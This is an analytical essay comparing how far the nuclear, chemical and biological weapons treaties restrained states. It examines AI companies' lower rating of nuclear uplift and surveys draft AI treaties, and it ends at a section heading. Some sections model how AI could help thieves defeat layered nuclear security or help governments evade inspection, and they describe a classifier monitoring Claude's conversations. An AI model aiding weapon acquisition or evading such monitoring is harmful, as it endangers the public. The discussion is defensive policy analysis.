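If governments would have behaved the same way without a treaty, it matters less whether its inspections and penalties keep up with events. States that never wanted a weapon are the most willing to join a ban on it, so members would show more restraint than non-members even if the treaty had no effect. Researchers call this the selection problem.

As an invented example, suppose that 10 of 100 states want a nuclear bomb and that a treaty does nothing to discourage them. If four of those ten join, along with 88 of the other 90, then 4 of the 92 members (about 4%) will have weapons programmes, against 6 of the 8 non-members (75%). Comparing the two rates would suggest that the treaty cut the risk by a factor of 17, even though it had no effect.

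States seem more likely to join weapons treaties that require little change from them. In *Legalizing Nuclear Abandonment*, Fuhrmann and Li studied the 109 states eligible to join regional treaties that keep nuclear weapons out of areas such as Latin America and Africa. States with military conflicts or nuclear-related resources were less likely to ratify. Similarly, the United States was already complying with the Biological Weapons Convention when it ratified the treaty in 1975, because President Richard Nixon had ended its biological weapons programme in 1969, according to NTI's *United States Biological Overview*.

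### Comparing like with like

Researchers can't rerun history without the NPT or assign countries to join it at random, so they have to rely on existing data. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, explains why those data make it hard to isolate the treaty's effect. Some members never wanted a bomb. Others wanted one and joined reluctantly, as South Korea did under American pressure in 1975 while it was trying to obtain the means to make plutonium. In other cases a new government inherited the commitment, as Iran's revolutionaries did from the Shah in 1979. The data show all of these countries simply as members, and a government that secretly wants a bomb has good reason to look like one that doesn't.

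Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to get around this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They used countries' measurable characteristics to estimate how likely each was to have ratified the NPT. They then paired country-years (one country in one year) that looked very similar except for NPT membership, and ran a regression on the matched pairs. By their estimate, a non-member had a 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, and a member had a 1.14% chance. If the estimate is right, membership cuts the risk by more than four-fifths.

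Matching only accounts for differences that researchers can measure. A leader's private wish for a bomb is not in any dataset, and it probably affects both the decision to join the treaty and the decision to build. Fuhrmann and Lupu tested how strong such a hidden factor would have to be to reverse their result, and found that it would have to be quite strong. Minor omissions are therefore unlikely to reverse the result, but a leader's wish for a bomb could easily be a strong factor.

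The data are also thin. Few countries have ever tried to build nuclear weapons, and historians disagree about when some of them started and stopped, so reclassifying a few cases can change a study's result. Of 13 earlier statistical studies that Fuhrmann and Lupu reviewed, six linked the NPT to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

Two analyses that also covered chemical and biological weapons show how much the results depend on how cases are coded. *Poor Man's Atomic Bomb* (Horowitz and Narang, 2014) compiled a list of past programmes and estimated what made states more likely to start one. *The Myth of the Poor Man's Atomic Bomb* (Poor Toulabi, 2021), a Dutch doctoral thesis, repeated the calculation after checking the list against its original sources. The figures below are hazard ratios. A ratio of 1 means treaty members and non-members were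 equally likely to start a programme, and 0.2 means members were a fifth as likely.

| Membership | Weapon pursued | Horowitz and Narang's data | Poor Toulabi's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | Nuclear | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| CWC | Chemical | 0.76 | 0.09 |
| BWC | Biological | 0.94 | 0.21 |

The NPT figure is nearly the same in both analyses because they used the same nuclear data. The chemical and biological treaties seem to have almost no effect in the first analysis and a large one in the second, although only the list of programmes changed. Poor Toulabi's list is better documented, but none of these ratios is corrected for selection. The CWC result is especially fragile because the treaty opened for signature in 1993, the test ends in 2000, and by Poor Toulabi's count no state began a chemical programme after the 1980s.

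### The nuclear states that never appeared

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy said that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear-armed states. There are nine today. More than 30 states have explored building a bomb, so lack of interest doesn't fully explain the low number.

CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* says that no country has managed to produce nuclear weapons while subject to the NPT and its safeguards. North Korea is a near exception, because it may have had enough plutonium for a bomb while it was still a party.

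The comparison with the 1960s is weaker evidence than it looks. Forecasters then focused heavily on which countries would soon be able to build a bomb, but many countries that could have built one had little reason to. Kennedy was also arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, so he had reason to stress the danger.

The timing of new programmes is more informative. Nearly a dozen states began trying to build a bomb between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple have done so since, according to *Nicholas Miller*, Brown University's profile of a political scientist who studied the decline. Some of these programmes began after the NPT was already in force. This doesn't settle whether the treaty worked, because membership grew throughout the 1970s and the IAEA needed years to conclude safeguards agreements. But something else may have changed at the end of the 1970s.

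### Pressure from Washington and Moscow

In the late 1970s Congress passed laws that required the government to cut off aid to countries that acquired certain nuclear technology. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that the threat of American sanctions has deterred states from starting nuclear weapons programmes, although sanctions have failed to stop programmes already under way. A list of sanctioned states doesn't show the deterrent effect, because it leaves out governments that gave up the idea in advance. If Miller is right, the states that went ahead should mostly be those with little American trade or aid to lose. His thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, observes that the new states seeking nuclear weapons since 1980 were "rogue" states outside the American sphere of influence, which fits this explanation.

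American pressure had mattered before these laws. Miller, in a passage quoted by The Dish's *Our War Against Nuclear War* (2014), says that India, Japan, Taiwan and Australia all began moving towards a bomb after China's first test in 1964, and that American efforts helped to stop all of them except India. Those efforts included urging allies to ratify the NPT. Taiwan ratified in 1970, which gave inspectors access to its plants, but it continued secret work. The programme ended only in 1988, after a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist defected and the United States, an ally Taiwan could not do without, insisted on closing the reactor that could have supplied the plutonium.

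Two reviewers in H-Diplo/ISSF, an online forum for historians and security scholars, object that Miller's account neglects the suppliers of nuclear technology. The Nuclear Suppliers Group began work in the mid-1970s, within a few years of the new sanctions laws, while NPT membership was also growing. Because these three developments came so close together, their effects are very hard to separate by looking at dates.

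Another reviewer objects that Miller leaves out the Soviet Union. The objection draws on Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), which argues that the two superpowers acted rather like a cartel. Each had learned that a nuclear-armed ally is harder to control, so both preferred a world with few nuclear states and were willing to coerce others to keep it that way. Coercing dozens of countries would have been too burdensome, but the bargain in the NPT persuaded most states to comply voluntarily, which left only a few to coerce.

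In August 1977 Soviet satellites spotted what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa's Kalahari desert. The Soviet Union told the United States, several Western governments put pressure on South Africa, and it abandoned the site. The two enemies had cooperated against a state that neither wanted to have a bomb and that had not joined the NPT.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that the nuclear nonproliferation regime has substantially reduced proliferation, but their theory implies that the treaty would be much weaker without the superpowers' cooperation. Their explanation is persuasive because it accounts for both the many states that comply without being threatened and the few that have not complied. The treaty's dependence on that cooperation is worrying because Russia has vetoed or obstructed sanctions monitoring for both North Korea and Iran.

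Security guarantees are another possible cause. A country that trusts the United States to defend it has less need for its own bomb, and many of the richest non-nuclear states are American allies. Lanoszka (2018), in *Atomic Assurance*, studied West Germany, Japan, South Korea and other allies, and found guarantees less effective than people usually assume. They are better at discouraging an ally from starting a weapons programme than at stopping one already under way, and they depend heavily on American troops in the region. Consistent with this, Poor Toulabi calculated that having a nuclear-armed ally made no statistically significant difference to whether a state sought nuclear weapons.

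Guarantees and sanctions both depend on what governments expect the United States to do. CNAS (2019), another Washington think tank, warned that the United States was weakening its threat of sanctions by punishing adversaries even when they limited their nuclear programmes, as it did with Iran. In March 2025 several American allies showed new interest in nuclear weapons arrangements, according to *One Year In*, an article in Columbia University's *Journal of International Affairs*. If the guarantees weaken and these allies still don't build nuclear weapons, the NPT will deserve more of the credit than it can safely be given now.

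### South Africa gives up its bombs

South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then dismantled all of them. It began exploring nuclear explosives in the 1970s, officially for peaceful uses such as mining, and had six bombs by the end of the 1980s. The program continued even after the United States stopped supplying fuel for South Africa's reactors. The United States did not always press for disarmament. According to Bell (2023), American officials made deals with some states, including South Africa, Israel and Pakistan, to keep their arsenals "opaque".

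President F. W. de Klerk ordered South Africa's nuclear bombs dismantled soon after taking office in 1989. By then the reasons for having them had weakened. Cuba had agreed to withdraw its troops from Angola, where they had been fighting South African forces, and the Cold War was ending. De Klerk also wanted to end the country's isolation. Many observers suspect that the white minority government did not want to leave nuclear weapons to its successors. Poor Toulabi finds the same motive in the winding down of the chemical and biological programmes, which the outgoing government also wanted to hide from the public.

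South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991, after it had dismantled its nuclear bombs, so the treaty did not cause the decision to disarm. It had failed to influence South Africa for two decades. De Klerk did not admit that the bombs had existed until March 1993, when IAEA inspectors went through the production records and concluded that South Africa's account was consistent. The treaty gave him a recognised way to prove that the bombs were gone, and it bound the government that took power in 1994. The NPT can help a leader who wants to disarm, but it probably can't make a leader want to.

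South Africa's biological weapons programme is harder for defenders of the treaties to explain, because the country began it in the early 1980s, after ratifying the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975.

### Why did states give up gas?

Governments have three plausible reasons for avoiding chemical weapons, apart from fear of retaliation. The weapons may be illegal, shameful or not very useful.

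The best-known argument that shame restrains states is Richard Price's *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997). Price points out that before any army had used poison gas shells in battle, governments at the 1899 Hague peace conference agreed not to use them. He argues that neither the cruelty of gas nor its military uselessness explains why people came to treat it as worse than high explosives, which also kill horribly. In his account, the condemnation developed through events such as the Hague agreement, and it made gas harder to treat as an ordinary weapon.

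Every major power in Europe had gas during the Second World War, and none used it on the battlefield there. The taboo Price describes can help explain this, but so can fear of retaliation in kind. The cases in which armies did use gas, such as Italy in Ethiopia and Japan in China, tend to support the second explanation, because the victims usually could not retaliate. But the taboo may also have been weaker when the attackers regarded their victims as uncivilised, as Price suggests.

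The argument that chemical weapons have little military value fits rich armies well. Their soldiers have masks and protective suits, wind can carry the gas back, and contaminated ground slows the attacker too. The argument does not fit Iraq well, since it made about 130,000 chemical munitions in the 1980s and used more than 101,000 of them, at first against Iran's larger forces. Poor Toulabi describes these weapons as a "force multiplier", meaning that they made up for a shortage of troops. Gas remains useful against people without protection, and Syria's government also used it against them.

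States that use banned weapons nearly always deny it. This suggests that some stigma survives, although a government that feared only sanctions would deny it too.

The United States and the Soviet Union, which had the largest chemical weapons stockpiles, were already getting rid of most of them before the CWC was finished in 1993. The US Congress ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile in 1985, and in 1990 the two countries agreed to cut their stocks to 5,000 tonnes each. The treaty is therefore not the only reason all declared stocks were eventually destroyed, but it did influence what states decided. Poor Toulabi reports that France gave up its weapons in 1988 because it expected to join, though it kept a research programme in reserve until the treaty was finished.

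India is even stronger evidence. It had publicly denied having chemical weapons, but in 1997 it declared a stockpile to the OPCW, which it then destroyed. Nobody had threatened to invade it or proved that it was lying. The obligation to declare and the prospect of inspections and equal treatment with other members seem to have changed what its government did.

Poor Toulabi also looked for combinations of conditions that regularly accompany the start or end of a programme. Most routes into chemical weapons predate the CWC, and membership alone was enough to explain several exits. This is partly because a state counts as giving up its weapons once it has declared them and placed them under international supervision for destruction, which the CWC requires of new members. A change of regime, such as the breakup of Yugoslavia, was also enough by itself in some cases.

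### A poor man's atomic bomb?

American officials in the 1980s often called chemical and biological weapons "the poor man's atomic bomb". If they were right, a stricter nuclear treaty could push states denied nuclear weapons towards chemical or biological ones, and some of the NPT's success would undermine the other two treaties.

Horowitz and Narang found that states seeking one type of weapon, whether nuclear, chemical or biological, were more likely to seek the others, so the weapons seemed to complement each other at that stage. But states that already had nuclear weapons almost never went on to start chemical or biological programmes. They took this as a sign that having nuclear weapons satisfies the demand for the other two.

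Poor Toulabi offers a simpler explanation. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France all had chemical weapons before they had nuclear ones, and a state can't start a programme that it already has. In the statistical model, their lack of new starts looked like a loss of interest. With the corrected list, neither seeking nor having nuclear weapons made a significant difference to whether a state sought chemical ones.

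Some governments may still have seen chemical or biological weapons as substitutes for nuclear ones. Iraqi officials told UN inspectors that their biological weapons were a "stopgap measure" until the nuclear programme succeeded. But most chemical and biological programmes had smaller aims. Rhodesia's and South Africa's were intended for assassination, sabotage and fighting insurgents, for which a nuclear weapon would have been no use. There is little evidence, then, that the NPT has led states to seek chemical or biological weapons instead of nuclear ones.

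### Counting programmes that nobody sees

Even the basic facts are uncertain for the BWC. In his 2018 presentation *Biological Weapons*, Seth Carus, a specialist at the US National Defense University, puts the number of countries thought to have had a biological weapons programme in the past century at around two dozen. Most programmes were small and short, and outsiders identified many of them only after they had ended.

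Analysts have also suspected states of having programmes that didn't exist. Horowitz and Narang listed 16 countries that had sought biological weapons since 1945, and Poor Toulabi removed nine of them for lack of evidence. Libya was long suspected of having a biological programme, but British and American experts who visited after 2003 found that it had none. Some accusations rest on little evidence. Egypt's entry in the Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance* includes a vague remark attributed to its president in 1970, an American allegation, and the argument that a country which hasn't ratified the BWC must be hiding something.

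On Poor Toulabi's list, four states had active biological weapons programmes in 1973, just after the BWC opened for signature, and six had them in 1990. Three of the six (the Soviet Union, South Africa and North Korea) were parties to the treaty by then. These numbers leave out China, whose status he could not determine, and the evidence on North Korea is weak. Even so, the record reflects poorly on the BWC's first fifteen years, when the Soviet Union also ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, hidden in Biopreparat.

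Britain, France, Canada and the United States had all abandoned their biological weapons programmes by the time the BWC opened for signature. Costs and changing military priorities explain much of this, and American officials had decided that nuclear weapons were a sufficient deterrent. Talks on a ban may have contributed to the American decision. But Poor Toulabi finds no state that gave up biological weapons as a direct result of the treaty's adoption or entry into force.

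The number of known programmes has fallen since 1990, with the end of the Iraqi and South African ones. This may be because fewer states have programmes, or because outsiders usually discover them late. If outsiders noticed only one in three programmes while they were running, and three countries had programmes today, there would be about a 30% chance (⅔ × ⅔ × ⅔) that outsiders knew of none of them. The US State Department accuses Russia and North Korea, both BWC parties, of having offensive programmes now, which they deny.

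A treaty could still have deterred governments that never started a weapons programme. Decisions not to start one leave few records, because a defence minister who rejects a proposal as illegal has no reason to announce it. The lack of evidence that the BWC worked is therefore not strong evidence that it failed.

### How much credit does each treaty deserve?

The NPT has probably reduced the spread of nuclear weapons by a meaningful amount, though confidence in that judgement should be moderate. The best statistical estimate and the history both support it, but some of the restraint came from American pressure, Soviet cooperation and export controls, and nobody can measure how much. The case would be weaker if records showed that several reluctant members had already lost interest in nuclear weapons before they signed. It would also be weaker if American allies stopped trusting Washington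 and began a wave of new weapons programmes, because that would suggest that American security guarantees had restrained them more than the treaty had.

The evidence that a treaty changed what states do is strongest for the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), at least on stockpiles. India declared weapons it had denied having, and inspectors confirmed their destruction. The CWC's effect on the use of gas is less certain, because stigma and low military value also discourage its use, and Syria attacked its own people with gas while it was a member. The discovery of a large hidden arsenal in a major member state would most weaken the case that the treaty works. The case would also be much weaker if more armies began using gas without serious consequences.

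The BWC has probably had some effect, though any judgement has to be tentative. Members can't run weapons programmes openly, which makes it harder to recruit scientists and train troops. But several members broke the treaty, and the Western powers had disarmed before it existed. Minutes of a government rejecting a biological programme on legal grounds would considerably strengthen the case that the treaty changed what states do, and another defector like Vladimir Pasechnik, who revealed the Soviet programme, would weaken it. Without inspections, historians may have to wait for such evidence until a government falls or opens its archives.

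## Do strong nuclear controls justify rating AI nuclear uplift lower?

Some AI companies rate AI help with nuclear weapons as a smaller risk than AI help with biological weapons. For amateurs this ranking is probably right, but the treaties are only a small part of the reason. The ranking is much harder to defend for governments, even though the NPT has probably restrained them more than the BWC has.

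### What the companies wrote

OpenAI at first tracked chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats as a single category. (A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.) Its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) split them up. Biological and chemical threats became a "tracked" category, so OpenAI tests major new models against set thresholds and releases a model that crosses one only with strong safeguards against misuse. Nuclear and radiological threats became a "research" category, which has no thresholds.

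OpenAI said that the expertise needed to make a working nuclear weapon is "significant, and classified", and that there are also "significant physical barriers to success, like access to fissile material". It also said that nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside a classified context", because of the resources it takes and the legal controls on information and equipment.

OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, not possible with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It did not specify which of these tests nuclear weapons fail. They meet the severity test, which requires thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The test they are most likely to fail is measurability, but being unable to measure a risk doesn't show that it is small.

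OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and EU law, gives the same reasons in almost the same words. Its upper two tiers for weapons risks cover only biological and chemical threats, so a model could give substantial help with a nuclear weapon without reaching either. OpenAI's position may change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, August 2026) reports that the company is revising the Preparedness Framework after its model Astra came close to the highest threshold for cyberattacks.

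The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most advanced AI, made a similar case in its January 2026 *Research Update*. It argued that the nuclear field differs from biosecurity and cybersecurity because it has "inherent physical barriers and mature security frameworks". The Forum thinks a malicious actor's main obstacle is getting nuclear material, not getting dangerous knowledge. It studied only theft and sabotage at civilian sites and left out weapon design, partly because studying it would have required classified information.

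Neither OpenAI nor the Forum mentions the NPT or IAEA inspections in these explanations. People often argue that strong treaties make nuclear uplift a lesser risk, which credits the treaties with more than the companies did.

### Which barriers need the NPT?

People who think nuclear risks are low often credit inspectors for protection that comes from the physics of nuclear material. Energy for Growth Hub's *Dispelling Overblown Security Risks of Nuclear Exports* (2026), a memo in favour of selling reactors abroad, argues that the risks are low partly because a thief who tried to get at reactor fuel without industrial equipment could receive a fatal dose of radiation within minutes. That danger would exist without any treaty. The memo also claims that other countries "immediately caught and sanctioned" the violations by Iran and North Korea, but Iran hid its nuclear work for about 18 years.

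One way to separate the barriers is to ask which of them would survive if the NPT collapsed.

| Barrier | What maintains it | If the NPT collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Physical difficulty | Enriching uranium or separating plutonium takes specialised plants | No change |
| Guarded material | National guards, fences and criminal law | The guards would stay, but more states might make material, and the IAEA would keep fewer accounts of it |
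| Secret knowledge | Secrecy laws in the nuclear-armed states | Little change |
| Legal control of equipment | National export licences, supported by the Nuclear Suppliers Group and Resolution 1540 | The licences would stay, but suppliers would find it harder to insist on comprehensive safeguards |

If the NPT collapsed, an amateur who wanted a bomb would therefore face almost the same obstacles at first. The amateur's odds of success might improve slowly over the following years if more countries built enrichment plants and some guarded their enriched uranium badly.

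Secrecy probably matters least of the four against a small group. Such a group could not build a modern warhead, but according to Lackner and Kara (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, it might be able to build a crude device from public information. This is why nuclear security specialists concentrate on the fissile material. For the same reason, whether a chatbot will discuss bomb design affects the risk less than it seems to.

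### The arithmetic of uplift

Suppose that building a weapon takes two independent steps, learning how to do it and obtaining the material. The chance of success is then the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second. The figures below are invented.

| Illustrative case | Knowledge step, without AI and with it | Material step | Success, without AI and with it | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
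| Amateur, nuclear weapon | 0.1 and 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.0001 and 0.0005 | 0.0004 |
| Amateur, biological weapon | 0.1 and 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.02 and 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Government with an enrichment plant, nuclear weapon | 0.5 and 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.40 and 0.56 | 0.16 |

AI makes the nuclear amateur and the biological amateur each five times as likely to succeed. But it raises the biological amateur's chance of success by 0.08 and the nuclear amateur's by only 0.0004, a 200-fold difference, because the nuclear amateur still has to get scarce material, whatever the AI explains. A company that measured only how much its model improved people's answers to technical questions would find the same improvement in both cases and miss this difference.

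This is the best argument for the companies' ranking, and it still holds if the guesses change. If the material step for a biological weapon were 0.02, which may be more realistic for an untrained person than 0.2, the biological increase would still be 20 times larger than the nuclear one.

However, the calculation covers only the chance of success, not the harm. Suppose that the amateur's nuclear device would kill 100,000 people and the biological attack 1,000. The expected extra deaths per attempt would be 40 for the nuclear device (0.0004 × 100,000) and 80 for the biological attack (0.08 × 1,000), so the gap shrinks from 200-fold to twofold. With a contagious pathogen, counting the harm could widen the gap instead, since OpenAI warns that a new agent as dangerous as the worst known ones might kill millions. Severity is therefore a strong objection to ranking nuclear uplift below help with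 a poison such as ricin, but a weak objection to ranking it below help with causing a pandemic.

Far more people seem likely to attempt biological attacks than nuclear ones because the equipment is easier to get, which would further increase the total biological risk.

The third row most weakens the companies' case for rating nuclear uplift lower. A government that already has an enrichment plant can make its own material but may lack expertise, and in this example AI adds twice as much for it as for the biological amateur. Libya had the Khan network's centrifuges but too few engineers, so good technical advice might have helped it more than it would help any terrorist.

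### Guards and inspectors

IAEA safeguards do little against a thief, who has to get past guards employed by the state or the plant's operator.

The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which opened for signature in 1980, is the main treaty on guarding such material. At first it mostly covered material in international transport. An amendment in force since 2016 extended it to material that a country uses or stores at home, and to protecting nuclear facilities from sabotage. It does not cover military material.

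The convention's highest category, Category I, covers material that has not been through a reactor and contains at least 2 kg of plutonium, or at least 5 kg of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 20% or more. These limits are a quarter and a fifth of the IAEA's significant quantities. Lower limits make sense for guarding material because a thief might steal several small lots.

No inspectors enforce this convention. A state may choose to invite IAEA advisers to review its security, and it can keep their report confidential. So the nuclear rules that matter most against thieves, like the BWC, have no compulsory inspections. Nuclear material is better protected than germs mainly because there is so little of it that governments can afford to lock up nearly all of it.

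AI may also help with the theft itself. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum and the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation brought nuclear security experts together with AI developers. Lackner and Kara, who wrote up the discussions, report general agreement that AI would help an attacker most in choosing a weak target and planning the attack. Nuclear regulators publish a great deal of technical material about plants, and until now few people could make sense of it all. Some experts doubted that the newest models add much, since older software could also sift large amounts of data.

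The usual protection against such threats is "defence in depth", which requires an intruder to defeat several independent layers of security. Suppose there are three layers and an intruder has a 10% chance of getting past each. The chance of getting past all three is 0.001, the figure for the amateur's material step above. If AI doubled the chance at every layer, the chance of getting past all three would rise eightfold, to 0.008. With the chance of success at the knowledge step also at 0.5, the amateur's overall chance would rise from 0.0001 to 0.004, which is 40-fold instead of fivefold. The biological increase would still be about 20 times larger. But a general-purpose tool weakens layered security more than a specialised one because it can help at every layer.

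This possibility became less remote on 1 September 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected computer systems, and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Nuclear plants normally keep their most important control systems off outside networks, and Lackner and Kara expect that an attacker would still need physical access to the highest-risk sites. Even so, a company whose own model is getting better at breaking into protected systems can't assume, when it rates nuclear uplift, that guarded nuclear material will stay as hard to obtain as it is now.

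Lackner and Kara conclude that nuclear regulators and operators will have to do most of the work of reducing this risk. The Forum paid for the workshops and its members benefit from this conclusion, but the reasons for it are sound. No AI company can know the weak points of every plant, and anyone can remove the safeguards from a model released for download.

### Could AI help a government hide a bomb programme?

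OpenAI's biological threshold concerns "novice" actors, meaning anyone with a basic technical background. The NPT binds governments, so its strength is not evidence about novices. The treaty does matter for governments, and the issue there is whether AI would weaken it.

Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, built a model of the race between hiding a programme and finding it. They give the world's ability to detect a secret programme a score of 50 at the start, and a proliferator's ability to evade detection a score of 20. The scores have no units, and only the gap between them matters. The chance of detection is

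0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(0.4 × gap))

where the gap is the evasion score minus the detection score. The chance never falls below 10%, because somebody might always notice something.

Evasion then improves along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120, while detection gains only nine points in ten years. Allison and Herzog assume 0.05 secret attempts a year, because they give each of about ten technically advanced states a 0.5% annual chance of starting one. They also test a large early investment in detection, and a version in which up to four times as many attempts occur once evasion is far ahead of detection. The results are the expected number of undetected attempts in ten years.

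| Evasion technology doubles every | Basic case | Chance of at least one | With large investment in detection | With more states tempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 0.17 | 16% | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| 25 months | 0.26 | 23% | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| 7 months | 0.40 | 33% | 0.39 | 1.44 |

The last figure, 1.44, corresponds to a 76% chance of at least one undetected attempt. Most of these results follow closely from the assumptions. In the fastest case, evasion overtakes detection after about 13 months, and the chance of detection soon drops to its 10% floor. The expected number of undetected attempts is then roughly 0.05 attempts a year × 0.9 × nine years, or 0.40. Extra investment hardly helps, because Allison and Herzog let evasion rise to 120 but detection only to 82.

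The model's starting point is also optimistic. With a gap of −30, its formula gives a chance of detection above 99.99%, although it was meant to match the IAEA's goal of about 90%. Inspectors have never detected violations that reliably, as Iraq and Iran showed. The model includes physical difficulty, the companies' main argument, only as the ceiling on evasion. It also counts an undetected attempt in full even if the attempt never produces a weapon.

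Allison and Herzog write that their index is "not intended as a predictive tool". Their more useful point is that AI may improve faster than nuclear detection. Companies make their models better at mathematics, coding and science for ordinary customers, and some of that skill carries over to bomb-making. Detection improves in occasional jumps, usually after a crisis such as the one over Iraq. If this is right, a low rating for nuclear uplift that relies on today's inspectors could go out of date without anyone noticing.

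Allison and Herzog argue that AI could be easier for governments to use in nuclear programmes than earlier technologies were, because states are likely to have people who already use it. They are responding to the argument that governments often struggle to use new technologies in these programmes, because doing so takes tacit knowledge and well-run institutions. Their reply is plausible for calculations and paperwork, but much less so for running a plant.

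### When the evidence is classified

Anthropic has dealt with the secrecy problem differently from OpenAI, by working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that maintains US nuclear warheads. For a year, NNSA staff probed Anthropic's Claude models for dangerous answers in a secure environment. The agency then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that it could share without revealing secrets, and Anthropic used the list to train a classifier that separates worrying nuclear conversations from innocent ones.

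In a preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying conversations, raised no false alarms and was right 96.2% of the time overall. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the test conversations were worrying, a far higher share than in real use. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear* reports more than 300 test prompts, all of them artificial, so perhaps 80 or 90 were innocent. A classifier with a true false-alarm rate of 3% could classify that many without a mistake. In 100,000 innocent conversations about nuclear topics, the same rate would produce 3,000 false alarms.

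The classifier raised false alarms after Anthropic began using it on a share of Claude's conversations, for example when users asked about events in the Middle East. A second step that reviewed several flagged conversations together identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running.

The project weakens one of OpenAI's arguments. Outsiders can't fully study nuclear weapons, but a government can test a company's models in secret and share enough to build a safeguard. OpenAI allows for something similar in its framework, where it promises to consult US officials and prioritise research on nuclear risks. But Anthropic's account of the classifier gives no measure of how much Claude could help a bomb-maker, so the public still has no direct evidence that nuclear uplift is low.

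More than 100 experts discussed nuclear and biological weapons at Asilomar, California, in April 2026, and the organisers then issued a statement, *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026). It says that AI must "reinforce—and never erode—barriers" to using either kind of weapon, and that developers should assess before release whether a model would "lower practical barriers" to acquiring them. It does not rank nuclear risks below biological ones. In *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026), the organisers accept that AI affects the two threats "in different ways", but argue that both pose the same problem, because companies may be the first to see a new capability but weapons experts are needed to judge whether it is dangerous.

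The principles contain no thresholds, so a company could endorse them without changing anything. They still suggest a reasonable compromise, in which a company spends more on biological safeguards because it thinks the biological risk is greater, but keeps testing for nuclear uplift in case it is wrong.

### Would biological inspectors change the rating?

The BWC's lack of inspectors, the other half of the popular argument, is a poor reason to rate biological uplift higher for amateurs. If a BWC inspectorate made 200 visits a year to the 10,000 sites in the earlier example, each site would have a 2% chance of a visit in any year. If inspectors recognised half of the weapons projects they visited, the biological amateur's chance of success would fall from 10% to 9.9%. Even this small reduction assumes that the amateur works at one of those sites, and a rented room is more likely.

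Inspectors would matter more if the main danger came from governments and large organisations. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, a Romanian summary of reporting by *The Guardian*, reports that some experts consider that danger more immediate. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London told *The Guardian* that in such cases AI amplifies existing expertise. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that researchers in several unnamed countries had tried to use Claude for potentially dangerous work on viruses or toxins. In one case, the researchers were planning experiments to adapt a bird flu virus to mammals.

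An inspector who visited that laboratory might learn who paid for the work and whether the government had declared it. But legitimate laboratories also do such experiments to prepare for pandemics, so the visit might not show what the work was for. The BWC's lack of inspectors is therefore a modest reason to worry more about AI help to state biological programmes, and almost no reason to worry more about amateurs.

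The better reasons to rate biological uplift higher for amateurs are that living material can multiply, the equipment is common, and a contagious agent can spread far beyond its release site. The nearest biological equivalents of nuclear guards are rules on who may hold dangerous pathogens and checks on orders for synthetic DNA, and the DNA checks are still largely voluntary in most countries. Compulsory, well-enforced DNA checks would give AI companies more reason to lower their biological rating than adding inspectors to the BWC would.

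## What do the three regimes imply for a treaty on AI?

Some researchers want a treaty that limits AI itself, not only the weapons it might help people build. Its negotiators would have to decide what to count, what to ban, who inspects and who punishes violations, as the negotiators of the NPT, the CWC and the BWC did. Researchers have drafted detailed answers to these questions, but governments have agreed on very little.

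### The drafts

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) provide the most complete draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, and think AI far more capable than people could wipe out humanity. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that halts development of more capable general-purpose AI, potentially for decades, while people keep using existing systems.

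Their limits apply to training, the computation that sets a model's weights, which are the numbers that determine how it behaves. The limits are measured in FLOP, and one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation.

| Activity | Threshold | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Smaller training runs | Above 10^22 FLOP | Inspectors approve and monitor the run |
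| Connected AI chips | More than 16 Nvidia H100s, or the equivalent | Only in declared, monitored facilities |

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the ban would affect few hobbyists. But it would have covered many leading models of that year, including China's DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how governments could check compliance with whatever rules they chose, and proposes no limits of its own. Newer work has mostly compared or refined such proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) classifies the measures in eight proposals, only some of which set a limit on computation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes an earlier proposal by Belfield for an agency modelled on the IAEA and a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the NPT.

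### Are chips like plutonium?

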